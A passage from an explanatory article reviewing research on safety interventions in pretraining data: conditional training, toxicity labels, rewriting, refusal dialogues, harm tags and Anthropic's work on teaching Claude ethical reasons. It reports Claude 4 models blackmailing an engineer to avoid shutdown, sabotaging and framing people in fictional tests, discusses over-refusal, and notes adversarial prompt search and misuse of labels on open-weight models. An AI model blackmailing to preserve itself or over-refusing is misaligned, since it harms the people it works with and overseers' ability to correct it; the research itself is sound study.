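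The researchers also tested whether the markers have to be present from the start of training. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when it began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Even the best models remained vulnerable. The researchers used another language model to search for prompts that would produce bad output, and the prompts were still becoming more effective at the end of ten rounds.

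Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used labels in plain English. They divided their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. They added an instruction such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the samples that scored at least 0.5, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" before 90% of those that scored below 0.1. They left everything in between unlabelled, so the classifier's least certain judgements didn't affect training.

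They compared this with a filter that replaced the 4.14% of samples scoring 0.5 or more with non-toxic ones. Across models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 17%. The labels reduced it by 61% when the non-toxic instruction also came before each prompt, but by only about 7% without that instruction. The labels mostly taught the models to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, and the instruction directed them to write the non-toxic kind.

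Labelling also didn't make models worse at detecting toxicity, whereas Longpre and colleagues had found that filtering did. Prabhumoye and colleagues gave each model 32 labelled examples in the prompt and asked it to judge whether new texts were offensive, lewd, deliberately insulting or aimed at a group. Models trained with instructions did 1.3% better than the baseline. Filtering didn't noticeably harm detection here either, perhaps because the filter removed so little text and the researchers replaced what it removed.

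### Rewriting, refusals and warnings

Maini and colleagues combined several of these approaches. They scored web pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3, keeping the information and explaining what was harmful or sensitive about it. It turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, gives a reason and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. It then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethical issues involved, which the researchers call moral education.

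They also tried harm tags, which are short warnings inserted into unsafe passages. Sam and colleagues, who used the same method, explain that each position has a 5% chance of receiving the tag and that the model learns to predict it like any other text. The developer can later use the tag to steer the model. While the model writes, software keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely each is to lead to the tag, and drops the half most likely to do so.

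Maini and colleagues had compared training on unfiltered pages with training on only the safest ones. They then added the steps one at a time to find out what each contributed, again measuring compliance after safety training and fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
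| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, but adding the rewritten pages more than reversed that loss. Adding refusal dialogues then improved safety by another 8.5 points, and adding moral education improved it by 5.1. By these figures the refusal dialogues helped more than moral education, although Maini and colleagues describe moral education as bringing the largest gain. Moral education might have helped more if it had come first.

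The tags produced the largest drop in the table, but their effect depended on including them in pretraining. When the researchers added tags only during later fine-tuning, the model still complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models with tags in pretraining also saw some tagged examples during safety training. But the result agrees with what Korbak and colleagues found when they introduced their markers later.

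As in the experiments by Sam and colleagues, the model may not have needed the original harmful text, because the improvement before the tags were added came from material a language model had written about harmful subjects.

### When deletion worked better than rewriting

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found the opposite for social bias. The researchers trained small models on a collection of child-directed speech, subtitles, encyclopaedia articles and other text. They measured bias by how often a model preferred a sentence that fitted a stereotype to one that contradicted it. They made two altered versions of the collection: the one described earlier, without toxic sentences, and another in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rewrote those sentences. In the second version, they deleted only the few sentences that Llama couldn't fix.

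Rewriting reduced bias far less than deletion did, though it slightly improved the models' general performance. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* suggests that the larger model may have introduced its own style and biases into the text. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required the rewritten sentence to keep its meaning, and a sentence can express a stereotype without rude words. "Women can't do maths" is more polite than many sexist insults but teaches much the same association. Maini and colleagues instead asked for versions that explained what was wrong with the original.

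The choice between deleting and rewriting also depends on what the developer measures. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the toxic parts of a text and kept its meaning. This reduced the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18 on GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. But a rewrite that preserves meaning can remove abusive wording, which toxicity classifiers detect well, and still leave a stereotype in place.

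The BabyLM models were tiny and worked by filling in missing words, so they couldn't hold a conversation or refuse a request. Their results are about the associations a model learns, while Maini and colleagues studied what a chatbot agrees to do. Deletion could be the better choice for changing a model's associations and still be the worse choice for changing which requests it accepts.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

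Anthropic has reported similar results from much larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct the Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose unethical actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI. In one test of this idea, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

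Anthropic left science fiction in the training data and trained base models further on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI characters who behaved well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted after later reinforcement learning.

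The company also trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in situations like those in the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers matched their best results from this approach using 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, compared with about 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on the chats also did better in a separate, broader assessment.

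The misconduct rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped that revision, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

This supports Tice and colleagues' view that good examples help, and the evidence comes from models that people use. Anthropic says it has applied these techniques to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. But the researchers didn't compare adding stories with removing bad ones, so their work doesn't show which would have helped more. They also don't know what makes the stories effective. They tried to portray AI characters with good mental health, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

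### What the alternatives cost

A model that reads many refusals may start refusing too much. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found no increase in refusals, but elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal. Tice and colleagues found a small loss of general ability. Across seven tests, the unfiltered model averaged 49% after post-training, the filtered one 48%, and the models with good examples 45% to 47%. The largest drops were in school science and everyday physical reasoning, where one of the models with good examples lost 11 points on each test.

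Rewritten text can also lose facts and variety. Maini and colleagues give the example of a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The page says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture from "a long time ago", and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history. The conversation explains the moral point clearly, but its opening mentions neither the city nor the year. A model that read only texts like this would learn less history.

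Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generative Data Refinement* that rewriting real documents preserves more variety than asking a model to invent new ones, because invented texts tend to repeat the patterns most common in the model's training. In the worst case, rewriting a whole collection takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it, although a developer can reuse the result. If a developer rewrote only the harmful part, and that part were 4% of the text, as in the collection used by Prabhumoye and colleagues, rewriting would take a little over 1% of the computation needed for training. Smaller models need even less computation, but when Jiang and colleagues used them to remove personal information without extra tuning, the models altered many more harmless passages.

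All these methods also depend on the classifier or model that decides what is harmful. Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier on their training text and to score the results for toxicity, as Longpre and colleagues did. A labelling mistake does less damage than a filtering mistake, because the model still reads the harmless page. But the label also affects what the model writes. If a classifier marks harmless posts in African American English as toxic, a model told to write non-toxic text may avoid the dialect, even though it has learned to understand it.

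Labels, like the hazard markers that Lee and colleagues used, are a weak safeguard for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it can choose the "bad" marker. With a model trained by Prabhumoye and colleagues, they can ask for a toxic post in plain English.
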